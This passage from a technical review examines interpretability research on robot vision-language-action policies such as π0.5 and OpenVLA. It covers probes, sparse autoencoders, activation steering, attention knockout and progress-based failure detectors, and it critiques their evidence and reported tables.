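SAEs find much richer object categories in models without robot training. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to VLMs such as CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and found features arranged in a hierarchy that matches the iNaturalist taxonomy, an expert classification of living things.

The nearest equivalent that Swann and colleagues describe is a single feature for lids in the π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID. It responds to metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes. It was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid", and in 336 other episodes, with instructions such as opening a pot. They say it is active while the robot grasps a lid, but on average it stays active for 99 per cent of the episode, so it more likely marks scenes that contain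 a lid. It counts as memorised under the DROID formula.

Features for words are harder to interpret. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on separate text tokens and one combined token per camera. One feature responded to the nouns in an instruction but not to its verbs or to the images. Fewer than ten features per layer seemed general, and many of those responded most strongly to words like "the" and "and".

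Some of the policies' internal directions also still correspond to words about motion. Häon, Stocking and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the feed-forward layers of π0 and OpenVLA, which process each token separately. They translated directions in these layers into the words that the language model associates with them, and found groups of directions with meanings such as "faster" and "slower" or "higher" and "lower". This method complements SAEs because the words come from the model's own vocabulary rather than from a person watching videos.

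These experiments left many of the distinctions a VLM can make untested. Lu and colleagues tested positions, drawers and grips. Molinari and colleagues predicted averaged image embeddings, which do not separate one object from another. The ImageNet test by Kachaev and colleagues covered only kinds of object. None tested whether a fine-tuned policy still represents what an object is made of, whether a cup is full, or what is written on a label. The SAE results do not show this either, because training an SAE on tabletop scenes does not reward it for learning a feature for a distinction that those scenes never show.

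## Does the policy use the information that a probe can read?

Robot policies use some of the information that probes can read, but nobody has shown that this includes task progress. Editing a VLA's activations along a probe's direction can make the arm lift higher, grasp a mug by its handle or pick a different object. The only published attempt to edit activations along a progress probe's direction failed, but the test was narrow. Experiments that block the routes between tokens show that π0.5 depends heavily on its image tokens, which also carry much of the instruction.

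### Writing to an activation with a probe

In steering, the experimenter chooses a probe reading, then uses the steering formula to move the activation along the probe's weights w by the smallest amount that produces that reading.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is the fraction of the task remaining plus the brightness of the scene, and the second is the brightness alone. Halfway through a task in a scene of brightness 0.3, the activation is (0.8, 0.3). A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 subtracts the brightness and correctly gives 0.5. To lower the reading to 0.3, the edit subtracts 0.1 from the first coordinate and adds 0.1 to the second, which gives (0.7, 0.4).

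In a real frame with 0.3 of the task left, only the first coordinate would have changed. The edit moves the task further along but also makes the scene brighter, which matters if a later layer combines the coordinates differently from the probe. For example, in a policy trained under constant lighting, a layer could track the task just as well with the sum of the coordinates as with their difference.

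| | Activation | Probe (difference) | Later layer (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| After the edit | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Real frame with 0.3 remaining | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The later layer uses progress information, but the edit has no effect on that layer. A direction that works well for reading progress from activations can work poorly for editing them, because a probe's weights have to pick up the signal and also cancel everything else that varies. An edit along w changes the cancelled quantities too. The average difference between real frames at the two stages, here (−0.2, 0), would be a better direction for the edit.

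### The failed attempt to steer progress

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the steering formula at layer 0 of the fine-tuned π0.5, using that layer's progress probe. They tried to move the policy's encoded progress forward by 0.2, which is two seconds of a ten-second task. The readings of separate probes at layers 1 to 17 did not change.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked the actions, using five demonstrations with five edits each. The edited policy's actions remained far from what the demonstrator did at the later moment, while the unedited policy, presumably given the later frame itself, came close. They conclude that progress is not steerable, but note that they tested only one direction, one layer and one size of edit. They suggest that stronger edits, or several at once, might work.

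The unchanged readings do not mean that the network discarded the edit. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so the edit persists unless a later layer cancels it. But the probe at layer j has its own weights, w_j. If the layers in between do not respond to the edit, the size of the change in that probe's reading is only

0.2 × |w_j·w_0| / ‖w_0‖²,

where ‖w_0‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the layer-0 probe.

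In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. If the two weight vectors have the same length, the later reading would move by about 0.004, too little to see on a graph.

The edit may also have been tiny compared with the difference between real frames. Its length equals the length of that difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the difference and w. The cosine is 0.71 in the two-coordinate example, but it could be much lower in π0.5, where a probe has many more disturbances to cancel. If it were 0.1, the edit would be a tenth as long as the real difference. It is also unclear which edit was made, because the main text gives 0.2 as the size of the shift, while the appendix's formula uses it as the new value of the reading.

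The test on actions was very demanding. Suppose the gripper is open above the pear when the edit makes the task seem 20 per cent further along. The images still show the pear on the table, so a policy that used progress sensibly would not start carrying it. It might close the gripper slightly earlier, but that would hardly reduce the distance to the demonstrator's later action. It would help to know how far the unedited policy's actions at the current frame were from that later action, to show whether the edit had changed its actions at all.

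Another possible problem is that the probe was trained on an average over tokens, while the action expert draws on individual tokens. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites an earlier study of five VLAs, which found that averaging over token positions destroys information that the actions depend on. An edit that gives the average the right value may therefore still give the wrong values to the tokens that the action expert uses.

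### Steering movements, grasps and choices of object

Steering has worked better for features closer to the robot's next movement. Häon and colleagues steered the policy with the feed-forward directions that they had matched with words about motion. Each direction is a fixed vector that the layer multiplies by a number that depends on the input. Overwriting these numbers while the policy ran changed the robot's movements without further training, so these directions affect the choice of action.

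Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used probes instead. They first tested what linear probes could read in the backbones of four VLAs: π0, π0.5, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens) and OpenVLA. R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the gripper's position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation. Upcoming movements were harder to predict in every model.

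Buurmeijer and colleagues found readable information in both kinds of architecture. They tested OpenVLA only on BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot recordings, and the other models only on LIBERO and DROID. The scores therefore can't show whether OpenVLA's activations are harder to read than π0.5's. R² for actions was about a third lower on DROID's real robots than in the LIBERO simulations, a larger difference than any between architectures.

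The controller uses the same steering formula, but with a target range instead of a single value. It does nothing if the probe's reading is already in the range, and otherwise moves the reading to the nearest limit. It adds the same vector to every token, which gives the smallest total squared edit that shifts the average by a given amount. With two tokens, for example, shifting the average by 1 takes a total squared edit of 1² + 1² = 2 if both tokens move by 1, but 2² = 4 if a single token moves by 2.

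Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the controller on π0.5, with 100 rollouts per method in simulation and 50 on a real robot. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted. "Value vectors" refers to Häon and colleagues' method.

| Preferred behaviour | Unedited | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Probe-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
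| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle (real) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (real) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller was also tested on lift height. In one test the arm had to lift an object no more than 10 centimetres, and in another at least 20. The controller kept the arm within these limits much more often than the unedited policy did, and task success remained high. With value vectors, the arm stayed within the 10-centimetre maximum in about 74 per cent of rollouts but never reached the 20-centimetre minimum. Directly clipping the commanded movements also worked well, so steering is not the only way to enforce a simple geometric limit.

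These results show that π0.5's later computation responds to changes along the probe directions, but they are weaker evidence about what the policy uses when its activations aren't edited. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the probes on rollouts of the unedited policy, so a probe for the choice of object could have learned any early sign of that choice, such as the arm drifting to one side. Pushing the activations along that probe's direction might then increase the drift without affecting any representation of a banana or a fork.

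Comparing edits along a probe's direction with equally long edits in random directions would also help. In π0 and π0-FAST, larger edits along a probe's direction generally produced larger changes in the corresponding movement, but a smooth network responds gradually to small edits in almost any direction. The comparison would be more informative because it would show whether the probe's direction changes the intended movement more than a random one does.

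The contrast with the failed progress experiment is hard to interpret because much else differed between the two experiments. Buurmeijer and colleagues adjusted the size of each edit to the current activation and repeated the edit throughout a rollout, so small effects could accumulate, with each chunk of actions lifting the arm a little further. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared individual action chunks after an edit of fixed size. A fairer comparison would use the adaptive controller on progress throughout a rollout and check when the gripper closes and opens.

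### Filtering activations by what successful attempts have in common

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered the part of the policy that generates actions, which in π0.5 is the action expert. They collected 15 rollouts per task, separated the successes from the failures, and built a filter from the two sets of activations. Their starting point is a conceptor, a matrix that preserves the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and shrinks the others. It multiplies a direction with variance λ by

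λ/(λ + α⁻²),

where α controls how much variance a direction needs to survive. With α = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20 per cent.

COAST combines a conceptor for successes with the opposite of a conceptor for failures. Suppose these multiply a given direction by s and f. If the two conceptors act on the same set of directions, the combined factor is

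c = 1 / [1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1].

A direction that varies a lot in both successes and failures (s = f = 0.9) gets a factor of only 0.10, while one that varies mainly in successes (s = 0.9, f = 0.2) gets 0.73. Miao and colleagues then mix this filter with the original activation, which multiplies each direction by 1 − β + βc. With β = 0.1, the first direction shrinks by 9 per cent and the second by about 3 per cent. COAST therefore weakens most of the activation slightly and the directions specific to success less, rather than adding a "success" vector.

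The table gives mean success rates for the version that uses the same filter throughout action generation. MetaWorld and RoboCasa are simulated benchmarks of tabletop and kitchen tasks. The middle column shows results for a simpler method that adds the average difference between successful and failed activations.

| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Average difference added | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
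| π0.5, MetaWorld | 57% | 67% | 79% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 76% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% |

As a control, Miao and colleagues applied the filter at the same strengths to random directions. Success fell by 3 points for π0.5 on MetaWorld and by 2 for GR00T, so shrinking the activations in general does not explain the improvement. The filter also did better than adding a single vector, which suggests that the relevant information occupies several directions. After they subtracted what successes and failures share, roughly ten directions remained, about 1 per cent of the action expert's 1,024 dimensions.

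The size of the gains is less certain. In the MetaWorld table, each task's result is labeled as the best success rate over nine settings, but according to the text, the researchers chose the settings on the fitting rollouts. The unsteered and steered π0.5 rates also look like fractions of 15, although the paper reports 30 test rollouts. If the researchers chose the best of nine settings on the same 15 test rollouts, luck alone could raise the reported rate by more than 10 points. The random filters are a good check on this only if the researchers chose their settings in the same way.

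Miao and colleagues conclude that the action expert retains useful information but does not fully use it. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the filter suppresses noise in a poorly trained policy. On LIBERO and MetaWorld, the team used early fine-tuning checkpoints because fully trained policies rarely failed there. Their real-robot tests of a π0.5 policy trained on DROID are more relevant to finished policies. With the filter, the success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials per task, even though they had not fine-tuned the policy on any of the tasks.

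Miao and colleagues also report that a filter fitted on one task can help with another, especially if the two tasks have similar failures. But some of the reported gains are impossible, such as an 80-point gain on a task where the success rate without steering was already 60 per cent. Until someone resolves this, the transfer results are poor evidence that tasks share an internal signal of failure.

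None of this shows that task progress is the signal involved, because successful and failed attempts differ in grip, arm position and speed as well as in how far they get. Fitting a progress probe to the same activations and checking how COAST changes the probe's output would be a first step toward testing whether progress is involved.

### Blocking routes between tokens

Attention knockout tests whether a policy depends on certain information by blocking the route that information takes. Shi and colleagues set chosen attention weights to zero in every layer. The remaining weights then grow so that the total is still 1. If an action token gives 50 per cent of its attention to images, 30 per cent to text and 20 per cent to other action tokens, blocking the text raises the image share to about 71 per cent and the action share to about 29 per cent.

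The experiments blocked the flow of information at two stages. The first intervention stopped image and text tokens from exchanging information in π0.5's backbone. The second stopped action tokens from attending to the images or the text during action generation. For OpenVLA, the first intervention removed access to the images while the model processed the prompt. Each success rate comes from 200 rollouts.

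| Policy | Blocked route | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | none | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| | actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| | actions to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | between images and text | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| | between images and text, and actions to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenVLA | none | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
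| | actions to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | actions to images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| | prompt to images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

π0.5 still succeeds in 96.5 per cent of LIBERO-Goal rollouts when its action tokens cannot attend to the text. This does not mean that it ignores the instruction. Its image tokens can take up the instruction in the backbone before action generation begins, and the action tokens can still attend to those.

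The last π0.5 row supports this explanation. When Shi and colleagues also kept information from the text out of the image tokens, success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 10.5 per cent, about chance for its ten tasks. On this suite, then, the image tokens alone can carry enough of the instruction for almost normal performance.

The same row shows that success on some other suites depends little on the instruction. With both routes blocked, π0.5 still succeeded in 71.5 per cent of rollouts on LIBERO-10 and 70.5 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial. The scene must often be enough to determine the action in these suites, which is consistent with π0.5's tendency to carry out the original task when the instruction names a different object.

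The LIBERO-10 results also show that a failure after a knockout can come from damage rather than missing information. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success to zero. Also blocking the action tokens' access to the text raised success to 71.5 per cent, even though the action tokens then had less information. Without input from the images, the text activations had probably become abnormal, so ignoring them helped. Shi and colleagues caution against equating failures under knockout with a policy's natural failures.

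Similar damage may explain the fall to 39.0 per cent on LIBERO-10 when the action tokens could not attend to any text. Across the suites, blocking all the text lowered the score by an average of 13.8 points, but blocking only the instruction lowered it by 1.3. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from blocking the other text tokens, a start marker and a newline. These tokens may carry useful information from the backbone, or they may only serve as a place for the action tokens' surplus attention to go.

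In OpenVLA, the image tokens come before the instruction and cannot attend to it, so the action tokens can get the instruction only from the text tokens. The text tokens can attend to the images, which would explain why OpenVLA sometimes succeeded when its action tokens could not attend to the images directly. But a missing instruction alone does not explain the zeros in the "actions to text" row, because a policy without the instruction should sometimes succeed on LIBERO-Spatial if the scene largely determines the task there.

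It is less surprising that π0.5 collapsed without access to the images. Shi and colleagues did not include the joint state in the text input, so blocking the images also removed the backbone's information about where the arm was. The policy needs this information whether or not it tracks progress.

### Which visual information matters?

Shi and colleagues also edited the camera images given to π0.5. Success on LIBERO-Object fell from 95.6 to 3.2 per cent when they replaced the gripper with background colour, but was 97.4 per cent when they covered it with a black patch. The patch hides the gripper's appearance but still shows where it is, so the policy seems to depend much more on the gripper's position than on its appearance.

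A progress probe can also rely on arm position to estimate what fraction of the task remains. The policy needs the same information to compute the next movement, so the two may use it for different purposes.

There is some evidence that the stage of the task affects the policy's computation. In a task to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, π0.5's action tokens attended more to the stove in the first half of the rollout and more to the pot in the second. This shift could come from a local cue, such as whether the stove is already on, rather than a general measure of progress.

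*Not All Features Are Created Equal* concludes more strongly that policies contain information they do not use. It reports decoding grounding, the link between language and the scene, with over 99 per cent accuracy, and infers that the policies' problem lies later, in the action pathway. But high accuracy alone does not show that the network connects the words to the scene, and the same limit applies to Jiang and colleagues' probes for the named object.

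Activation patching could test such claims more directly. It copies selected activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applies this method to π0.5's action expert and GR00T N1.7's action decoder under changed instructions. For task progress, researchers could copy activations from a later frame into an earlier one. Copying all of them would prove little, because the policy would then receive the whole later scene. The useful comparison would be between frames with the same arm position and grip that differ only in how much of the task remains, for example with two objects left to move in the earlier frame and one in the later.

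### Letting a probe choose among actions

A probe can improve a robot's behaviour even if the policy does not use the information the probe reads. Zhang, Nie and colleagues sampled 16 actions from a policy and used their probe for a value-like target to help choose among them. On the LIBERO-Goal task of pushing a plate, the success rate was 26.7 per cent with the policy's default (greedy) choice, 33.7 per cent with a random choice among the samples, and 44.3 per cent with the probe's help.

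Only part of the 17.6-point improvement can be attributed to the probe. Random choice accounts for 7.0 points, perhaps because varied actions help the robot escape situations in which the greedy policy gets stuck. The remaining 10.6 points come from a selector that uses simulated success and reward as well as the probe's score, so some of that gain could come from checking the simulated outcomes, which a real robot cannot do without a simulator or a predictive model.

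The probe may still have contributed a lot. If the simulator gives a reward only when the task is complete, all 16 actions will have the same reward at most steps, and the probe's score would then determine which one is selected. Running the selector once without the probe and once with only the probe would show how much each part contributes.

Selection also cannot produce an action that the policy never proposes. If each sample has a 10 per cent chance of being good, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one of 16 independent samples will be good, and an accurate selector can find it. If each sample has a 0.1 per cent chance, that falls to 1.6 per cent. Buurmeijer and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to control the lift height by selection. With up to 100 samples at each decision, the robot met each height limit in fewer than 10 per cent of rollouts, whereas editing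 the activations changed the policy's actions.

In Zhang, Nie and colleagues' experiment, the probe's score goes to the selector and never enters the policy. The improvement shows that the activations contain information useful for choosing actions, but without the probe, the policy would generate the same 16 candidates from the same observation.

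## Can a progress readout tell that a robot is failing?

A progress readout can detect many failures that delay a robot, but it misses those that leave the robot on schedule. It is unclear how much the policy's activations contribute to the published scores, because the detector also contains a clock that nobody has tested by itself.

### An alarm for falling behind

Bhardwaj and colleagues built the detector from a linear progress probe and the average length μ of a successful attempt. At step t, a robot on schedule should have 1 − t/μ of the task left. The detector subtracts this from the fraction that the probe reads, ζ̂_t:

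s_t = ζ̂_t − (1 − t/μ).

It raises an alarm when s_t exceeds a threshold δ. A robot ahead of schedule has a negative score, so it never triggers the alarm.

Suppose that putting the pear on the plate takes ten seconds on average and that δ is 0.2. With plausible readouts, four attempts might look like this:

| What happens | Time | Readout | Expected | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm has been frozen since 5 s | 7.5 s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
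| The pear slips and rolls back across the table | 6 s | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | yes |
| The arm has paused since 5 s but will still succeed | 10 s | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes, falsely |
| The arm carries an apple instead, on schedule | 8 s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | no |

A frozen arm triggers the alarm only after a delay. If the readout was on schedule when the arm froze, the score grows by 1/μ per step and reaches the threshold δ after δμ steps, which is two seconds here. A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. The alarm misses the apple because an ordinary progress probe hardly responds to the instruction.

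### Disturbed camera images

In their August 2026 paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the detector on the fine-tuned π0.5 in VLABench. They collected 300 normal rollouts on six tasks. In other rollouts, they disturbed the camera images with pixel noise, a colour shift, blur or black patches, starting a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The detectors apparently had to flag the disturbed rollouts, whether or not the robot later failed.

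The main competing method is the failure detector from *SAFE* (2025), which is trained on a policy's last-layer activations from both successful and failed attempts. One version, SAFE-MLP, uses a small network to score each moment and adds up the scores. The other, SAFE-LSTM, has a recurrent memory. A third kind of detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual an activation is compared with those from normal runs. The table gives AUROC for single moments and for whole episodes, where each episode is assigned its highest score.

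| Detector | Moments, tasks in its training data | Moments, other tasks | Episodes, tasks in its training data | Episodes, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress detector | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.910 | 0.851 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.917 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.827 | 0.849 | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.986 | 0.859 | 0.775 | 0.719 |

The progress detector did well for a method that never trains on disturbed runs. Its lead was clearest when the disturbance was new to the other detectors, where its episode AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.894 for SAFE-MLP. Bhardwaj and colleagues also call it the only detector whose scores for single moments do not drop on "unseen" tasks, but both SAFE versions also improve on those tasks. As in their other transfer tests, these tasks were new to the detector but not to π0.5.

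Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the alarms to the robot no longer making progress, which causes the readout to stagnate. The disturbance could also affect the readout directly. The probe reads layer 0, close to the vision encoder's output, so a blurred image might give a wrong reading even while the arm moves correctly. The scores for single moments fit either explanation. They were 0.994 for blur and 0.938 for noise, but only 0.802 for black patches and 0.750 for colour shifts, which the researchers say leave enough of the scene visible for the policy to keep going. Adding blur to recordings of successful demonstrations would separate the two effects, since the movements would stay the same.

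### Natural failures in simulation

In the October 2026 paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the detector without the artificial disturbances on their 600 VLABench rollouts of π0.5, half of which were failures. They marked by hand the moment each failed attempt went wrong and counted every later frame as a failure frame.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the progress probe with SAFE and with Robometer, a video-trained model proposed as a general-purpose reward model for robots (*Robometer*, 2026). They also tried several monitors that learn what successful runs look like and flag departures from them. FAIL-Detect can use either DINO image features or the policy's activations. One part of FIPER detects unfamiliar images, and another measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. To test transfer, they trained on three of the six tasks and tested on the other three, covering all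 20 possible splits.

| Monitor | Input | Episodes, all tasks | Frames, all tasks | Episodes, held-out tasks | Frames, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | activations | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
| SAFE-MLP | activations | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 |
| SAFE-LSTM | activations | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| FAIL-Detect | activations | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.571 |
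| FAIL-Detect | images | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.656 |
| FIPER, image part | images | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| FIPER, action part | actions | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.800 |
| Robometer, as released | images | 0.779 | 0.666 | – | – |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | images | 0.922 | 0.830 | – | – |

The probe's 0.909 means that a failed attempt had a higher peak score than a successful one in about 91 per cent of pairs. SAFE and the fine-tuned Robometer did slightly better, but they had also trained on 300 failed attempts, whereas the probe used only successful demonstrations. The probe was clearly worse than both at picking out individual failure frames.

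An operator has to choose one threshold, and here the probe looks less impressive. Bhardwaj and colleagues report how many failures each monitor had caught at various points when it raised false alarms in 5 per cent of successful attempts:

| Monitor | Caught halfway | Caught at three quarters | Caught by the end | Mean time of first alarm (fraction of the episode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% | 0.60 |
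| SAFE-MLP | 8% | 41% | 77% | 0.75 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 37% | 59% | 72% | 0.53 |
| Robometer, as released | 8% | 21% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 34% | 62% | 72% | 0.56 |

If 10 of a robot's 100 attempts fail, the probe at this setting would catch about 6 of the failures and raise 4 or 5 false alarms. Around two fifths of the alarms would therefore be false.

The mean alarm times are hard to compare. By the paper's definition, they include only failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that misses late failures can look faster. They are also measured from the start of the attempt. Bhardwaj and colleagues had marked when each failure happened, so they could have reported the delay between the failure and the alarm, which matters more to someone who wants to stop the robot.

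The probe adds a negligible 0.026 milliseconds once the policy has computed its activations, while Robometer takes about 550 milliseconds. π0.5 can produce new activations every half second, so Robometer would barely keep up. SAFE-MLP takes 0.12 milliseconds, which is slower than the probe but not by enough to matter on a robot.

### What a clock alone can score

The term t/μ in the detector grows at every step, whatever the robot does. Suppose a probe has learned nothing and always reads 0.5, and that successful attempts take 100 steps on average. Then

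s_t = 0.5 − (1 − t/100) = t/100 − 0.5.

The readout peaks at 0.6 in a successful attempt that ends at step 110, and at 1.5 in a failed attempt that runs to step 200. Any threshold between these values separates the two attempts, although the readout contains no information about either.

The problem arises when a simulator stops successful attempts early and lets failures run to a time limit. LIBERO works this way, and *SAFE* acknowledges that a detector could perform perfectly there just by counting steps. SAFE-MLP could have the same problem because it adds up its scores over time. *SAFE* therefore compares all LIBERO attempts at a task at the step where the shortest one ended. In its other experiments, all attempts at a task lasted equally long. With these precautions, SAFE-MLP had a mean AUROC of 0.81 in simulation on tasks in its training data and 0.78 on new tasks. On a real robot,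 none of the detectors tested got above 0.64 on new tasks.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured a clock baseline, which uses only the number of steps to tell failures from successes, in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, where the median successful attempt took 13 replanning steps and the median failure 28. The baseline's AUROC was 1.000. Four other detectors scored between 0.836 and 1.000 on whole attempts, but only between 0.444 and 0.629 on the first five steps.

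Only 14 of those 500 attempts failed, so the second set of scores is very uncertain. With a distracting mug in the scene, 51 attempts failed, the step count scored 0.999, and the four detectors scored between 0.509 and 0.600 on the first five steps. Part of this drop is expected, because many failures may not have begun that early. None of the four detectors was a progress probe, so the experiment shows how large the length effect can be but not how much it contributed to Bhardwaj and colleagues' results.

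A monitor's output can depend on elapsed time even if the monitor has no built-in clock. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a VLM meant to judge from an image whether a robot was failing. Once the time limit had passed, it labeled the run a failure even if the robot had succeeded.

Neither of Bhardwaj and colleagues' papers reports a clock-only baseline or states whether attempts stopped at success.

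Some of the October results suggest that elapsed time alone does not explain how well the probe detected failures in simulation. If failures had lasted twice as long as successes, as in the example, nearly all of them would probably have ended above the alarm threshold, but the probe missed 36 per cent of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran the same evaluation on a probe trained on the released Robometer's activations, and its AUROC was just 0.61. That probe's typical error on successful rollouts was about 18 per cent of the task, which is too small to hide a large difference in length. Successes and failures were therefore probably closer in length than in the example, though a smaller difference could still have raised the scores.

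Scoring individual frames makes the attempt's length matter less, but a clock can still score well because failure frames come late. The table shows what the constant readout of 0.5 would score on one successful attempt of 110 steps and one failed attempt.

| Failed attempt | Episode AUROC | Frame AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Goes wrong at step 80, runs to step 200 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Goes wrong at step 80, stops at step 110 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
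| Goes wrong at step 20, stops at step 110 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In the second row, both attempts are equally long, so a clock cannot distinguish the two episodes, but it still ranks their frames very well. The progress probe's frame AUROC of 0.788 is lower than the clock's in that row. On the VLABench rollouts, a clock might have matched or beaten the probe, depending on when the failures began.

Comparing attempts at the same task and the same step would settle the question, because the expected fraction is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving only the probe's reading. Li and colleagues use a version of this test that compares only attempts still running at a given step. They note that late comparisons then include only the slower successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues could run the test on their existing rollouts.

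A timeout is a sensible precaution in a working robot and takes almost no effort to add. A progress probe is therefore worth adding only if it catches failures sooner than a timeout would, or catches some that a timeout would miss.

### Does the detector need the policy's activations?

The simulation results give little reason to think that the probe detects failure better than image-only monitors on familiar tasks. The two image-only monitors had higher frame scores (0.857 and 0.850, compared with the probe's 0.788), and their episode scores were only about 0.03 lower than the probe's.

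On held-out tasks, the image-only monitors dropped to about 0.66 for episodes, while the probe stayed at 0.900. The drop seems to come from the method rather than the input, because FAIL-Detect also fell to 0.634 when it used the activations. A monitor that flags anything unfamiliar will flag a new task even when the robot is doing it correctly.

The progress detector may also have had an advantage, because it needs an expected length for each task, which the August paper assumes is known or easy to estimate. For a new task, somebody would have to time some successful attempts first. FIPER's action part doesn't use an expected length, and its frame score on held-out tasks was 0.800, about the same as the probe's 0.794.

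A fairer test of the activations keeps the progress method and changes only the input. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this with PaliGemma, whose progress readout is less accurate than π0.5's (an R² of 0.69 against 0.83). The PaliGemma probe detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the π0.5 probe in the same experiment. (The same π0.5 probe appears to score 0.909 in the main table, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Progress read from a VLM with no robot training can therefore detect failures nearly as well. The remaining gap could again come from π0.5's familiarity with these scenes rather than from its training on actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test a progress probe on DINO features, which would show whether this method of detecting failures needs a VLM.

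### On a Franka arm

The real-robot test used a Franka Research 3 arm and a π0.5 model fine-tuned on six tasks, with 60 demonstrations of each. The tasks included stacking wooden blocks, moving an open bag of sweets and pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues evaluated the monitors on 20 rollouts per task, half of them failures, and report that the progress probe had the highest score overall.

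In the table behind this claim, the last column is labeled as the average over the six tasks, but for most monitors it differs from the mean of the six scores beside it.

| Monitor | Printed average, all tasks | Mean of the printed task scores | Printed average, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| FAIL-Detect on activations | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.70 | – |
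| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| FIPER, image part | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The probe ranks second to FAIL-Detect on the recomputed means. The printed averages might come from pooling the frames of all tasks, which can give a different AUROC, but the caption describes them as averages across tasks. A typing error could explain the probe's row, since changing its coffee-bean score from 0.26 to 0.62 would give exactly the printed 0.78. A single typing error could not explain SAFE-MLP's row, because the corrected score would have to be above 1, the maximum AUROC. The averages for held-out tasks do match their rows, so the probe's lead there (0.81 against 0.69 for the next best) is more trustworthy.

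The coffee-bean score of 0.26 is strange because it means that failure frames usually got *lower* scores than normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the probe struggles because spilled beans take up a small part of the image and the robot's actions may look normal. But if the activations contained no sign of the spill, the score should be near 0.5.

This could happen if the robot works faster than the demonstrations. Suppose it pours in 80 steps when the expected length is 100. An accurate probe reads 1 − t/80, so the score is

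s_t = (1 − t/80) − (1 − t/100) = −t/400,

which falls to −0.2 by the end. If the robot spills some beans and keeps pouring, all the failure frames come late and have the lowest scores of the attempt. The detector measures only delay, and a spill need not cause one.

That explanation does not account for the held-out result, in which probes that had never trained on the coffee-bean task scored 0.84 on it. Training on a task should not make a probe so much worse at it. With only ten failed attempts per task, chance may have played a large part, and an error in the table is also possible.

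### A probe for the last steps before a failure

A probe can also learn to recognise approaching failure directly, without estimating progress. Mahato and Ren (2026) tried this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, using an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO-10. They ran 100 attempts at five tasks with normal images and another 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the image, which lowered the success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. They then trained a linear classifier on layer 16 activations to recognise steps shortly before a failure.

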